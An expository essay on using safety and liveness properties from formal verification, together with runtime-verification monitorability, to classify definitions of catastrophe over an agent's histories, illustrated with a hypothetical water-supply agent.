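# Safety and liveness properties as a way to classify catastrophe definitions over agent histories

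## Agent histories, judges and catastrophe definitions

Safety and liveness properties are two kinds of requirement that computer scientists place on a program's behaviour over time. Roughly, if a program violates a safety property, some finite part of its record shows the violation, while a liveness property requires something that may still happen, however long the record has grown. The distinction goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which separated claims that something will not happen from claims that something must happen, as part of proving concurrent programs (several processes running at once) correct. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) explains that few such programs were supposed to terminate, so Lamport had to generalise the older proof methods, which dealt with programs that produce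 a result and stop.

The same distinction applies to definitions of catastrophe for an agent that acts in the world. Under some definitions, but not all, an observer can tell from the record so far whether a catastrophe has occurred. "Safety" is a technical term throughout, so a requirement can be very important to a city's safety without being a safety property.

### Actions, observations and histories

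An agent that operates a city's water supply takes one action at each step, such as opening a valve, raising the chlorine dose or handing control back to the human operators. It then receives one observation, such as a set of pressure and water-quality readings. After three steps, the log might contain "open valve 4, pressure normal", then "raise dose, chlorine normal", then "wait, pressure low".

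Write A for the set of actions and O for the set of observations, both finite. A finite history of length n is a sequence

h = a₁o₁a₂o₂ … aₙoₙ,

where aᵢ is the action and oᵢ the observation at step i. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, collect all of these in the set H, the union of (A × O)ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The case n = 0 is the empty history, the log before the agent has done anything. An endless history has no last step. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write Ω for the set of all endless histories, though they attach a numerical reward to each observation, which a definition of catastrophe does not need.

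A prefix of a history is its first n steps, for some n. A continuation is whatever follows a prefix. If h is a finite history and w is an endless one, then hw is the endless history that begins with h and continues as w. Every finite history is a prefix of many endless histories. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a 2025 paper with a very general definition of agents, requires at least two actions and at least two observations, so there are at least four possibilities for the next step and at least 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, for the next ten. A longer history rules out more endless histories, but it never leaves only one.

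Bowling and Elelimy describe an agent as a rule that assigns to each finite history a probability distribution over the next action, and an environment as a rule that does the same for the next observation. The history does not include either rule. Two agents with quite different rules can produce the same history for years, and that history does not show what either would have done if the observations had been different.

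Lamport's successors worked with sequences of program states, whereas an agent's log holds actions and observations. The theory still applies to these logs. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, make no assumptions about the internal structure of a state, so one can treat each action together with its observation as a single symbol. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, notes that real agents often do not observe the full state of their surroundings, so an agent's log, unlike a sequence of program states, may not contain everything important about the world.

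### Why the histories have no end

Some tasks have a natural end, such as a game that finishes when a player wins or loses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts these with tasks such as traffic control and data-centre cooling, where the agent acts indefinitely. Manna and Pnueli draw the same contrast with the term "reactive systems", which are systems meant to maintain an interaction with their environment rather than compute a final result. Their examples include operating systems and programs that control industrial plants, and a waterworks also fits the definition.

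Researchers who train agents often cut the run at some convenient step. Bowling and Elelimy object to basing a theory of continual learning on this practice, because nobody can reset the real world into repeatable episodes. Cutting the run can also change what a definition of catastrophe means. If every run stops at step 1,000, "the agent never returns control" comes to mean "the agent does not return control in the first 1,000 steps".

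A fixed stopping time would also make the judging problem look easier than it is. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) calls a requirement finitary if, for some number of steps H, any two endless histories that agree on their first H steps either both meet the requirement or both break it. If every run stopped at a step known in advance, every requirement would be finitary, and anyone who waited until that step could settle all of them. That could take a long time. If the city hires the agent for twenty years at one step a minute, H is about 10.5 million, and in general a verdict is guaranteed only on the last day of the contract.

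The obvious objection is that no pump or computer runs for ever. This is true, and endless histories are a simplification. Lamport, defending the use of infinite sets of program states, observes that schools teach arithmetic with infinitely many integers because a finite stock of them would be more complicated. I̶t̶s̶

 counterpart here is a last step that nobody knows and that every definition would have to mention. Runs that do stop fit in without trouble. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, repeat the final state for ever, and Manna and Pnueli also allow dummy events. In Alpern and Schneider (1986), *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, where the endless sequence already goes by the name "history", a terminated run is simply one whose state no longer changes.

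Suppose the operators switch the water agent off at step 500, before it has returned control, and the rest of the history is padded with "no action, no reading". The agent never returns control in the padded history, so whoever writes the definition has to say whether switching it off counts as getting control back.

### The catastrophe set, the requirement and the judge

Manna and Pnueli treat a property as the set of endless sequences that have it. A definition of catastrophe likewise picks out a catastrophe set C, which contains the endless histories that are catastrophic under the definition. The requirement P is the set of endless histories without the catastrophe, which is the complement of C in the set Ω of all endless histories.

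Treating a catastrophe definition as a set of histories, C, leaves out some information. Two definitions that pick out the same histories count as the same definition, however they are worded. Severity is also lost, since C may contain both a history with one poisoned reservoir and a history with ten without marking the second as worse. The set is still enough to ask what can be established from a log. The terms "safety" and "liveness" always describe P, the complement of C. This convention matters because a set and its complement usually fall into different classes, so applying the label for one to the other would usually give the wrong answer.

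A judge is anyone or anything that reads the finite history so far and returns a verdict on it, such as an engineer with a printout or a monitoring program. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, gives such a monitor three possible outputs: the property holds, the property fails, or a question mark. The question mark is needed because executions are typically infinite, but only a finite prefix is available at any moment. Similarly, a judge of catastrophe can convict (the history lies in C), acquit (it lies in P) or withhold a verdict.

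A sound judge convicts or acquits only when no continuation of the agent's history could overturn the verdict. Ten years of good behavior may make a judge confident about the eleventh, but a sound judge does not acquit if some continuation would still lead to the catastrophe.

The basic case makes two simplifying assumptions. First, the judge knows nothing about the world beyond the log, so every sequence of actions and observations counts as a possible continuation, even a physically impossible one. Second, the log is truthful and complete about everything the definition mentions. If the definition mentions poisoned water, the readings show at each step whether the water is poisoned. Neither assumption is true of any real waterworks, but without them it is hard to tell whether a difficulty comes from the definition, from poor sensors or from the judge's ignorance of how the waterworks operates.

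### Knowing about a catastrophe and preventing it

Whoever writes the definition decides what counts as a catastrophe. A city council may regard a day without water as a nuisance and a month as a disaster, and formal methods cannot determine where it should draw the line. The distinction between safety and liveness bears on when a judge can know of the catastrophe, which depends on the definition C and the log. Whether anyone can still prevent the catastrophe is a separate question, and in the water example it depends on valves, pumps and people.

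Whether a catastrophe can still be prevented is a separate question from whether a judge can know that it will happen. Suppose that at step 10 the agent opens a tainted reservoir through a valve that nobody can close again, and that the water takes 40 steps to reach the mains. From step 10 on, no one can keep the poison out of the taps, yet the readings from the mains stay normal until step 50. Conversely, operators with an emergency switch may be able to take back control at any step, but a judge who knows this still does not know whether they ever will.

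### Five definitions for one water supply

The water agent starts work at a test site, a single pumping station, and is supposed to stay there until auditors approve it. The city might adopt any of the following definitions of catastrophe.

| Name | A history is catastrophic if | A near miss, which lies in P |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | the water is ever poisoned | The agent opens a tainted reservoir, and an operator closes the valve before any of it reaches the mains. |
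| No handback | the agent never returns control to the operators | The agent returns control at step 2,000,000. |
| Late handback | the agent does not return control within the first 100 steps | The agent returns control at step 100 exactly. |
| Permanent outage | from some step on, the supply stays down for good | The supply fails every night and comes back every morning, for ever. |
| Audit | the agent leaves its test site before an audit passes, or no audit ever passes | Nine audits fail, the tenth passes, and the agent then leaves. |

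"Late handback" adds a deadline to "No handback", so every history that is catastrophic under "No handback" is also catastrophic under "Late handback". The converse is false, because an agent that returns control at step 340 is catastrophic only under "Late handback". Under "Permanent outage", an interruption is not catastrophic if it eventually ends, however long it lasts. A city that goes a year without water before its supply returns would not count, which may be a reason to prefer a different definition.

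"Audit" has the most complicated form. Its requirement follows a pattern that Alpern and Schneider call "Until": an event of one type eventually happens, and every event before it is of another type. Here the agent must eventually pass an audit and spend every earlier step at the test site. Calling an agent that sits at a pumping station for ever a catastrophe stretches the word a little, but the requirement that it eventually pass has a purpose. Manna and Pnueli describe a specification that forbids two processes to be in their critical sections (the stretches of code that only one process may execute at a time) simultaneously, but does not require that each process eventually gets its turn. A program that never lets any process in satisfies that specification. Similarly, an agent that never passes an audit and never leaves would satisfy a rule against leaving early, but the city would never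 get the operator it paid for.

Suppose a sound judge reads the water agent's log as it grows, minute by minute. To find out which of these five catastrophes the judge could ever announce, and at what step, we can take a log of any length and look for two continuations, one that puts the whole history in C and one that puts it in P. As long as both exist, the judge has to withhold a verdict.

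## Safety requirements, liveness requirements and mixtures of the two

Suppose the readings first show poisoned water at step 50. Up to step 49, the water stays clean forever in some continuations and not in others. At step 50 no clean continuation is left, so a sound judge can convict under "Poisoning". Under "No handback", a sound judge can never convict. However long the agent has kept control, it could return control at the next step, so some continuation always avoids the catastrophe.

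Lamport described both kinds of property only informally in 1977. Alpern and Schneider made the difference between them precise in 1985, and *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport 2019) credits them with the exact definition of liveness.

### Bad things and bad prefixes

Informally, a safety property is a requirement that some "bad thing" never happens. To state this exactly, write w[n] for the first n steps of an endless history w. Then P is a safety property if

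(∀w ∈ Ω) ( w ∉ P ⇒ (∃n ≥ 0)(∀v ∈ Ω) w[n]v ∉ P ).

In words, every infinite history that violates P has a bad prefix, which is a prefix whose continuations all lie in C. A sound judge who has read a bad prefix can convict.

The definition puts very little restriction on what the bad thing is. Alpern and Schneider point out that it only has to be discrete, meaning that it happens at an identifiable point in the history. No single line of the log has to show it. *Defining Safety and Liveness*, a set of online notes on their paper, uses the example "if x=0 then x=1 three steps later". A similar rule for the water agent might be that chlorine is back to normal three steps after every alarm. A judge has to compare two lines of the log to see that this rule was broken, but the break still happens at a specific step. Lamport places the violation at the last step of the shortest prefix that violates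 the property.

The bad thing must also be irremediable, meaning that once it happens, no later event can make the history meet the requirement that it never happen. The damage itself may well be reversible. If the operators flush the pipes within the hour, before anyone drinks, the log still contains a poisoned reading. The council can excuse short episodes by defining the catastrophe as a full day of poisoned water, so that the bad prefix ends a day later. If it excuses every episode that eventually ends, the requirement is no longer a safety property, because clean water could still follow any stretch of poisoned water, however long.

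The requirement behind "Poisoning" is a safety property because every history that breaks it has a bad prefix. Such a history has a poisoned reading at some step n, and every endless history that begins with the same n steps has the same reading at step n, so those n steps form a bad prefix. The argument for "Late handback" is the same with n = 100. Lamport's own definition of safety would not cover "Late handback", because he considers only properties that stay the same when one adds or removes repeated states, and a deadline at step 100 depends on the number of steps.

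Gumm's *Another Glance at the Alpern-Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness* gives an equivalent description of safety properties as exactly the requirements that one can specify by a set of disallowed finite histories. For "Poisoning", this set contains every finite history with a poisoned reading. There are infinitely many of these, but a judge can check any one of them in full.

### Good things that may still come

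A liveness property is, informally, a requirement that some "good thing" does happen. The formal definition is

(∀h ∈ H)(∃v ∈ Ω) hv ∈ P,

so every finite history has at least one continuation that meets the requirement, and there are no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider argue that this is the defining feature of liveness. If some finite history were beyond rescue, then that history would itself be a bad thing, and the requirement would be at least partly a safety property. They add a line from Cicero in a footnote: "While there's life there's hope."

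The requirement for "No handback" is a liveness property, because any finite history can be extended with a step in which the agent returns control, and the resulting history meets the requirement whatever comes afterwards. This classification depends on the assumption that every sequence of actions and observations is a possible continuation. If the agent has cut the only cable to the control room, a continuation in which it returns control still counts as possible, and only a judge who knows about the cable could rule it out.

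The requirement behind "Permanent outage" is that the supply never goes down for good, which means that after every step there must be a later step at which the supply is up. This is also a liveness property, because any finite history can continue with the supply up for ever. The good thing here is that the supply is up at infinitely many steps. The return of the water one morning does not fulfil the requirement, because the supply could fail that night and never come back. Alpern and Schneider make the same observation about starvation freedom, the requirement that a process makes progress infinitely often. They regard this as a fundamental difference between good things and bad things, because a bad thing always happens at an identifiable point.

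Ω, the set of all histories, is the only requirement that is both a safety property and a liveness property. At least one history violates any other requirement. If that requirement is a safety property, the violating history has a bad prefix, but a liveness property has no bad prefixes. So if a definition counts at least one history as catastrophic, its requirement is only a safety property, only a liveness property, or neither.

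Deciding whether a requirement is safety, liveness or a mixture can be harder than these examples suggest. Naumovich and Clarke (2000), in *Classifying Properties*, complain that it can demand significant mathematical insight from an analyst, and they propose a different taxonomy. A computer can classify requirements written in a suitable formal language. Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, gives algorithms for requirements in propositional linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "next". Recognising safety is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and the algorithm for liveness takes doubly exponential time.

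### A topology on histories

Alpern and Schneider's main result is that every requirement can be built from safety and liveness properties. Their proof uses topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and limits, and follows a suggestion from the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin.

For a finite history h, let [h] be the set of all infinite histories that begin with h. If h is the log in which the agent opens valve 4, raises the dose and waits, then [h] contains every infinite history that starts with those three steps. The sets [h] are the basic open sets. A set is open if it is a union of basic open sets, and closed if its complement is open. A set is dense if it has a member in every non-empty open set.

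Two histories are near each other in this topology if they share a long prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines a distance on the same space. Two histories that agree on exactly their first n steps are 2⁻ⁿ apart, so two water logs that first differ at step 11 are 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, apart.

Let wₙ be the history in which an agent waits for n steps, returns control at step n + 1 and then waits for ever. Under this distance, as n grows, wₙ converges to the history in which the agent only ever waits. Every wₙ meets the requirement behind "No handback", but the limit breaks it. A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, so this requirement is not closed.

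The safety properties are exactly the closed sets. A finite history h is a bad prefix if and only if [h] lies inside C, so P is a safety property if and only if every history in C belongs to some [h] that lies inside C. This is equivalent to C being a union of basic open sets, which means that C is open and P is closed.

The liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. P is a liveness property if and only if every [h] contains a member of P. Every non-empty open set contains some [h], so such a P is dense.

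### Splitting a requirement in two

**Theorem 1.** Every requirement P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

For the proof, let cl(P), the closure of P, be the set of all infinite histories that have no bad prefix. It contains every history in P and every catastrophic history that a sound judge could never identify as catastrophic from a finite prefix.

The closure cl(P) is the smallest safety property that contains P. It is a safety property because any history outside cl(P) has a bad prefix h, and every history that begins with h is also outside cl(P). It is the smallest because every safety property Q that contains P also contains cl(P). Each prefix of a history in cl(P) has a continuation in P, and therefore in Q, so the history has no bad prefix with respect to Q and must belong to Q.

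Now let L contain the members of P together with everything outside the closure:

L = P ∪ (Ω \ cl(P)).

Intersecting L with cl(P) removes everything outside the closure and leaves P, so cl(P) ∩ L = P. L is also a liveness property, because every finite history h has a continuation in L. If h has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, h is a bad prefix, so all of its continuations lie outside cl(P) and are therefore in L.

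Alpern and Schneider show the last step by contradiction. If L were not dense, removing an open set from the closure would give a smaller safety property that still contained P. Gumm later showed that topology is not needed, and Amjad and colleagues have checked a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They first prove a mirror image of the theorem, which applies directly to C. Any catastrophe set divides into the histories that have a bad prefix, which a judge will convict at some step, and the histories that have none, which no sound judge will ever convict. Every history in "Poisoning" has a bad prefix, while no history in "No handback" has one.

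The requirement in "Audit" can be violated with or without a bad prefix. If the agent leaves at step 7 without having passed an audit, the first seven steps are a bad prefix, since no later audit can change where the agent was at step 7. If the agent stays at its pumping station and fails every audit, there is no bad prefix, because it could always pass the next one. The requirement is therefore neither a safety property nor a liveness property, and it splits as follows.

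| Part of the requirement | What breaks it | Can a judge catch this? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: the agent never leaves before an audit passes | Leaving at step 7 with no audit passed | Yes, at step 7 |
| Liveness: an audit eventually passes | Failing every audit, for ever | No |

This liveness part is the simple one that Alpern and Schneider give for their "Until" pattern. The formula in the proof gives a slightly weaker one, "an audit eventually passes or the agent leaves early". An agent that leaves early meets this weaker part automatically but breaks the safety part, so the combined requirement is unchanged. Other liveness parts can also work, and the formula always gives the weakest of them.

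Alpern and Schneider published a second proof in 1986, which gives a procedure that can be carried out by hand. It uses a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an endless history and accepts it if the machine passes through some accepting state infinitely often. An automaton for "Audit" needs two states, "on trial" and "approved", of which only "approved" is accepting. The machine starts in "on trial", moves to "approved" when an audit passes, and stays there. If the agent leaves while the machine is in "on trial", the machine has no transition to make and rejects the history.

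To get the safety part, one deletes any state from which the machine can no longer reach an accepting state (here there are none) and then makes all remaining states accepting. The new machine accepts an agent that stays on trial forever and still rejects one that leaves early. To get the liveness part, one keeps "approved" as it was and sends every missing transition to a new accepting state. That machine accepts an agent that leaves early and rejects one that stays on trial forever. Alpern and Schneider's own example is total correctness, the requirement that a program halts with the right answer. It splits into a safety part (if the program halts, the answer is right) and a liveness part (the program halts).

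The two parts also need different kinds of proof, which was the practical reason for separating them. To prove that the agent never leaves early, the city could use an invariance argument and check that each step preserves the condition "at the test site or already approved". To prove that the agent eventually passes an audit, the city would need a quantity that cannot fall for ever, such as the number of unrepaired faults, and a reason why that quantity keeps falling until the agent passes. This second proof would have to draw on facts about the agent and its auditors, and the city could not replace it by reading more of the log.

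### Requirements that fail only together

**Theorem 2.** If at least two different steps are possible, every requirement P is also the intersection of two liveness properties.

The proof is short. Let a be the step "wait, pressure normal" and b the step "raise dose, pressure normal". Let Lₐ be the set of histories that from some point on consist only of a, and L_b the set of those that from some point on consist only of b. Both are liveness properties, because one can append an endless run of a, or of b, to any finite history. No history belongs to both. Now consider P ∪ Lₐ and P ∪ L_b. Adding histories to a dense set leaves it dense, so these are liveness properties as well. Their intersection is

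(P ∪ Lₐ) ∩ (P ∪ L_b) = P ∪ (Lₐ ∩ L_b) = P ∪ ∅ = P.

Plotkin had already shown this for requirements expressible in temporal logic, and Alpern and Schneider extended it to all requirements. *Defining Safety and Liveness* describes the result as having no obvious intuition. One way to understand it is that each of the two liveness properties has an escape clause, and no history can use both.

Two requirements can each have no bad prefix and still have one jointly. Take the requirement behind "Poisoning", that the water is never poisoned, and weaken it to "the water is never poisoned, or the history ends in an endless run of a". This weaker requirement has no bad prefix, because even after a thousand poisoned readings the endless run might begin at the next step. The same is true with b in place of a. But a history cannot end in both runs, so the first poisoned reading already shows that the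 two requirements cannot both be met.

The same thing can happen with rules a council might actually write. Suppose the water-quality office requires that, if there is ever a contamination alarm, valve 4 eventually stays closed for good. The supply office requires that, if there is ever such an alarm, valve 4 is open at infinitely many later steps. Any log can continue with the valve closed for ever, which satisfies the quality office's rule, or open for ever, which satisfies the supply office's. Both rules are therefore liveness properties, and a judge applying only one of them would never convict. But after the first alarm no continuation satisfies both, so together the rules are equivalent to "there is never a contamination alarm", a safety property that neither office wrote down.

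A safety property and a liveness property can interact in the same way. In an example from Lamport, the safety property is that a number x starts at 1 and every step that changes x multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The liveness property is that x is odd infinitely often. Multiplying by 2 obeys the safety property, and the liveness property alone rules out no finite sequence of steps. But once x is even, it stays even under the safety property, so after the first multiplication by an even number the two properties cannot both be satisfied. A pair of properties S and L is machine closed if this cannot happen, meaning that every finite history that satisfies S has a continuation that satisfies both S and L.

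Dederichs and Weber criticised Alpern and Schneider's definitions for permitting such pairs, which they called an anomaly. They wanted specifications to use only liveness properties that are compatible with the accompanying safety property. Abadi, Alpern and colleagues replied in *Preserving Liveness* (1991), and a note on the paper's publication page calls the critics' reaction naive. Dederichs and Weber's preference is still sensible for anyone defining catastrophe. If the pair is not machine closed, a judge who checks only the safety part will miss some convictions or make them late. The pair constructed in Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it is always machine closed. Any finite history that is not a bad prefix for cl(P) has a continuation in P, so a judge can reach every possible conviction by checking the closure alone.

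### Rival definitions of liveness

Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition of liveness is correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well defined. But they argued that no definition could be more permissive, because a requirement with a bad prefix forbids something. They also considered two stricter definitions.

- **Uniform liveness:** there is a single endless history v such that hv meets the requirement for every finite history h.
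- **Absolute liveness:** the requirement is not empty, and if an endless history v meets it, then hv also meets it for every finite history h.

Every absolute-liveness property is a uniform-liveness property, and every uniform-liveness property is a liveness property. The requirements behind "No handback" and "Permanent outage" satisfy all three definitions. If control comes back somewhere in v, it still comes back when any number of steps are added to the beginning of v. Likewise, if the supply is up infinitely often in v, adding steps to the beginning does not change that.

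The two definitions classify requirements such as "every alarm is eventually followed by a repair" differently: this is a liveness property but not an absolute-liveness property. A history with no alarms and no repairs meets the requirement, but adding one alarm at the start violates it because that alarm is never repaired. Alpern and Schneider thought this was a good reason to reject the stricter definition, because guaranteed service is a standard example of liveness. Sistla makes the same point about requiring that a requested resource is eventually allocated, and treats absolute liveness as a special class within liveness.

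Their counterexample to uniform liveness is more contrived. Suppose the supply must eventually come from the north reservoir for good if the agent's first action is to open valve 4, and must otherwise eventually stop coming from there for good. Every finite history has a continuation that meets this requirement, but no single continuation works for all of them, because the right one depends on the first action.

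They challenged anyone who preferred a stricter definition to produce a property that meets the broad one but does not seem to be liveness. Theorem 1 gives another reason to keep the broad definition. If P has no bad prefix, the only safety property that contains P is Ω, so any split of P into a safety part and a liveness part must use P itself as the liveness part. If the rule about alarms and repairs did not count as liveness, it could not be split this way at all. In a related uniqueness result, *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) shows that the dense sets are the only candidate for liveness, given the definition of safety and three conditions that liveness usually satisfies.

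Plotkin, who had supplied the topology, was unhappy with the broad definition, however, because liveness is not closed under intersection, as the two offices' rules show. Combining several safety properties does give another safety property, and a judge applying them together convicts as soon as any one of them has failed. *Programming interfaces and basic topology* (2009) similarly notes that it seems difficult to say anything interesting about dense sets in general.

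Uniform liveness does not answer Plotkin's complaint, since both offices' rules are uniform-liveness properties, but absolute liveness very nearly does. If two absolute-liveness properties share a history v, then hv belongs to both of them for every finite history h, so the pair has no bad prefix. Either two such requirements contradict each other before the agent has done anything, or no finite history rules out satisfying both. This seems an advantage for anyone who has to combine many requirements, but absolute liveness excludes every rule of the form "each alarm is followed by a repair".

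Another candidate definition of liveness drops the condition that no finite history can refute the requirement. Amjad and colleagues note that Lamport's informal notion of liveness could be read as a guarantee property, meaning a requirement that, whenever it is met, some finite part of the history is enough to show it. They add that van Glabbeek has used the term "liveness" in this way. Guarantee properties are the open sets of the topology, so the intersection of any two is also a guarantee property, which meets Plotkin's objection. On this reading, "No handback" still has a liveness requirement behind it, because if control comes back, a finite log shows it. "Permanent outage" does not, because no finite log shows that the supply will keep returning. However, "the agent returns control at its very first step" would count as liveness, although a judge can see an agent break it after one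 line of the log.

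## When a judge can convict, acquit or only wait

Splitting a requirement into a safety part and a liveness part shows which catastrophes a judge can announce, but it doesn't cover histories that turn out well. An engineer who has to sign off the water agent wants to know whether any log, however long, could justify an acquittal, and the council paying for it wants to know whether another year of monitoring could bring any verdict. Answering these questions requires the good prefixes as well as the bad ones.

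### Three verdicts on a finite log

The judge's three verdicts have standard names in runtime verification, the practice of checking a system while it runs. After a finite history h, the verdict is:

- violated, if every continuation of h lies in C, so that h is a bad prefix and the judge convicts;
- satisfied, if every continuation of h lies in P, so that h is a good prefix and the judge acquits;
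- inconclusive, if h has one continuation in C and another in P, so that the judge has to wait.

For any log, the judge can convict, can acquit or can only wait, and exactly one of these is true. Convictions and acquittals are permanent, because every continuation of a longer log also continues the shorter log it extends. The basic case here assumes that the log is complete and that the judge knows nothing about the world beyond it. What Bollig calls classical runtime verification makes the same two assumptions.

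"Inconclusive" describes what the judge can tell so far; the history itself lies in C or in P whether or not anyone can tell which. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, accordingly treat the question mark as the absence of a truth value, not as a third one. As a result, the verdicts on the separate clauses of a definition don't always determine the verdict on the whole. Suppose every pressure reading is either normal or low. Before the agent's first step, "the pressure is normal at some step" and "the pressure is low at some step" are both inconclusive, but the requirement that at least one of them hold is already satisfied, because the first reading must be normal or low. If the second clause is instead "valve 4 opens at some step", both clauses are still inconclusive, and so is the combined requirement.

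So no rule for combining two question marks gives the right answer in both cases. This means the council cannot assign one judge to each clause and then combine their verdicts. Amjad and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the full set of histories that settle each clause, and they show that these sets can be combined.

### The interior and the boundary

A judge who always waits is sound but useless. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) requires monitors to be sound, then compares them with a maximal one, which reaches a verdict on every history that has a bad or a good prefix. From here on, "the judge" means a sound judge who reaches a verdict on every such history at the earliest possible step.

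For requirements in temporal logic, such a judge can be a program. Peled and Havelund describe the usual algorithm in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*. To decide when to acquit, the program starts with an automaton that accepts exactly the catastrophic histories and deletes every state from which the automaton could no longer accept anything. It then reads the log line by line, updating the set of states the automaton could be in. It acquits once that set is empty, because no possible continuation is then catastrophic.

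For "Audit", this automaton has a state "on trial", where it may stay forever, and a state "left early", which it never leaves. It has no transition for passing an audit while on trial, so the set becomes empty at that step. A second automaton, built for P, produces the convictions in the same way. The work per line can grow exponentially with the length of the formula but does not grow with the length of the log.

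The topology on histories gives a simple description of what this judge can achieve. The interior of a set X, written int(X), is the union of all basic open sets [h] contained in X. The boundary between C and P, written ∂C, is the set of histories in both the closure of C and the closure of P.

**Theorem 3.** The judge convicts at some step on exactly the histories in int(C), acquits at some step on exactly the histories in int(P), and waits for ever on exactly the histories in ∂C. Every history falls under one of the three:

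Ω = int(C) ∪ int(P) ∪ ∂C.

Let w be an endless history. The judge convicts w at some step if and only if w has a bad prefix h. Then [h] lies inside C and contains w, so w is in int(C). The same argument with good prefixes covers acquittals. If w is in neither interior, then each of its prefixes has a continuation in C and a continuation in P. So w is the limit of a sequence of catastrophic histories and also of a sequence of histories without the catastrophe, which puts it in both closures. Conversely, a history in both closures has no bad prefix and no good prefix.

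No judge can safely reach a verdict about a history on the boundary, because at every step some continuation would make a conviction wrong and another would make an acquittal wrong.

Every boundary history belongs to either C or P. P is a safety property exactly when the whole boundary lies in P, because then every catastrophic history is in int(C). For the guarantee properties of the previous section, which the runtime-verification literature usually calls co-safety properties, the whole boundary lies in C, because every history that meets such a requirement has a good prefix. A judge that never reaches a verdict is therefore tolerable when P is a safety property, since the history must meet the requirement, but when P is a co-safety property the history would be a catastrophe that the judge never reports.

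If the boundary is empty, there is a fixed step by which the judge has reached a verdict on every history. Peled and Havelund prove this with a tree whose nodes are the inconclusive logs. Each log branches into the inconclusive logs that are one step longer, and there are finitely many of these because the sets of actions and observations are finite. An infinite tree would therefore contain an endless branch, which would be a history without a verdict. No such history exists, so the tree is finite, and the judge always has a verdict one step after the longest branch ends. Requirements with an empty boundary are thus the finitary ones from the discussion of fixed stopping times.

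The argument fails if there are infinitely many possible observations. Suppose the first reading can be any positive whole number k, and the agent has to return control within k steps. The judge can decide each history by step k, but k has no upper limit, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every history.

### Always, sometimes or never

Peled and Havelund classify requirements by how often violations show in a finite log and, separately, how often fulfilments do. In the judge's terms, conviction is possible "always" if every history in C has a bad prefix, "never" if no history in C has one, and "sometimes" otherwise. The same scale applies to acquittal, with P in place of C and good prefixes in place of bad ones. The two trivial definitions, under which everything or nothing is catastrophic, fit more than one label and can be set aside. The five definitions for the waterworks are classified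 as follows.

| Definition | Convict | Acquit | The judge waits for ever if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Always | Never | no reading ever shows poison |
| No handback | Never | Always | the agent keeps control for ever |
| Late handback | Always | Always | (does not happen) |
| Permanent outage | Never | Never | (happens on every history) |
| Audit | Sometimes | Always | the agent stays at its test site and never passes an audit |

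The engineer can never certify that the agent has met the requirement behind "Poisoning", because the water could still be poisoned after a century of clean readings. By contrast, the agent meets the requirement behind "No handback" as soon as it returns control, whatever it does next.

"Permanent outage" is the worst case. The water can always come back and can always fail for good, so the judge can never reach a verdict from the log. "Audit" is better than one might expect from its mixed requirement, because the judge eventually reaches a verdict on every history except those in which the agent stays on trial forever.

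Classifying a requirement as safety or liveness determines only the column for convictions. The requirements behind "No handback" and "Permanent outage" are both liveness properties, but the judge can acquit every well-behaved agent under "No handback" and none under "Permanent outage". This difference matters to someone who has to decide when to stop supervising the agent, but not to someone who only wants an alarm.

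Four of the nine combinations are still missing, and the waterworks can supply them too.

- Always convict, sometimes acquit: poison reaches the water before the operators have fitted a filter. Once the filter is in place and the water was clean until then, the judge acquits. If nobody ever fits one and no poison ever comes, the judge waits for ever.
- Sometimes convict, never acquit: either "Poisoning" or "No handback" occurs. The first poisoned reading settles the matter, but an agent that quietly keeps control escapes conviction.
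- Never convict, sometimes acquit: "Poisoning" and "No handback" both occur. A handback acquits the agent at once. Without one, the judge can say nothing, even about water that has been poisonous for years.
- Sometimes convict, sometimes acquit: poison reaches the water before any handback, or the supply goes down for good and no handback ever comes. Early poison convicts and a handback after clean water acquits. Without either, the judge never learns whether the supply is gone for good.

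Peled and Havelund call the last class "quaestio", Latin for question, because it lies outside safety, liveness and their mirror images. In a later journal article, *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, they classify all requirements of linear temporal logic by the positive and negative verdicts available in finite time.

### Monitorability

The most common single test of whether monitoring is worthwhile comes from Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks. They call a requirement monitorable if every finite history has some finite continuation that is a bad or a good prefix, so that a verdict remains possible however the agent has behaved so far.

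Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, recounts that Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability for a requirement together with the history that the monitor had already read, and that later work made it a property of the requirement alone. In this later work, an ugly prefix is a finite history after which the monitor can never reach a verdict, and a requirement is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

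In terms of Theorem 3, a requirement is monitorable if and only if its boundary has empty interior. A finite history h is ugly exactly when none of its endless continuations ever receives a verdict, which means that [h] lies inside the boundary. Since the sets [h] are the basic open sets, the boundary has empty interior exactly when no history is ugly, that is, when the requirement is monitorable.

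Every safety property passes the test. Its boundary lies inside P, so if the boundary contained some [h], every continuation of h would be in P. Then h would be a good prefix, and the judge would acquit after reading it instead of waiting. Co-safety properties pass by the same argument, with P and its complement swapped. In the table above, every definition with an "always" in either column is therefore monitorable, and "Permanent outage", which has "never" in both columns, is not.

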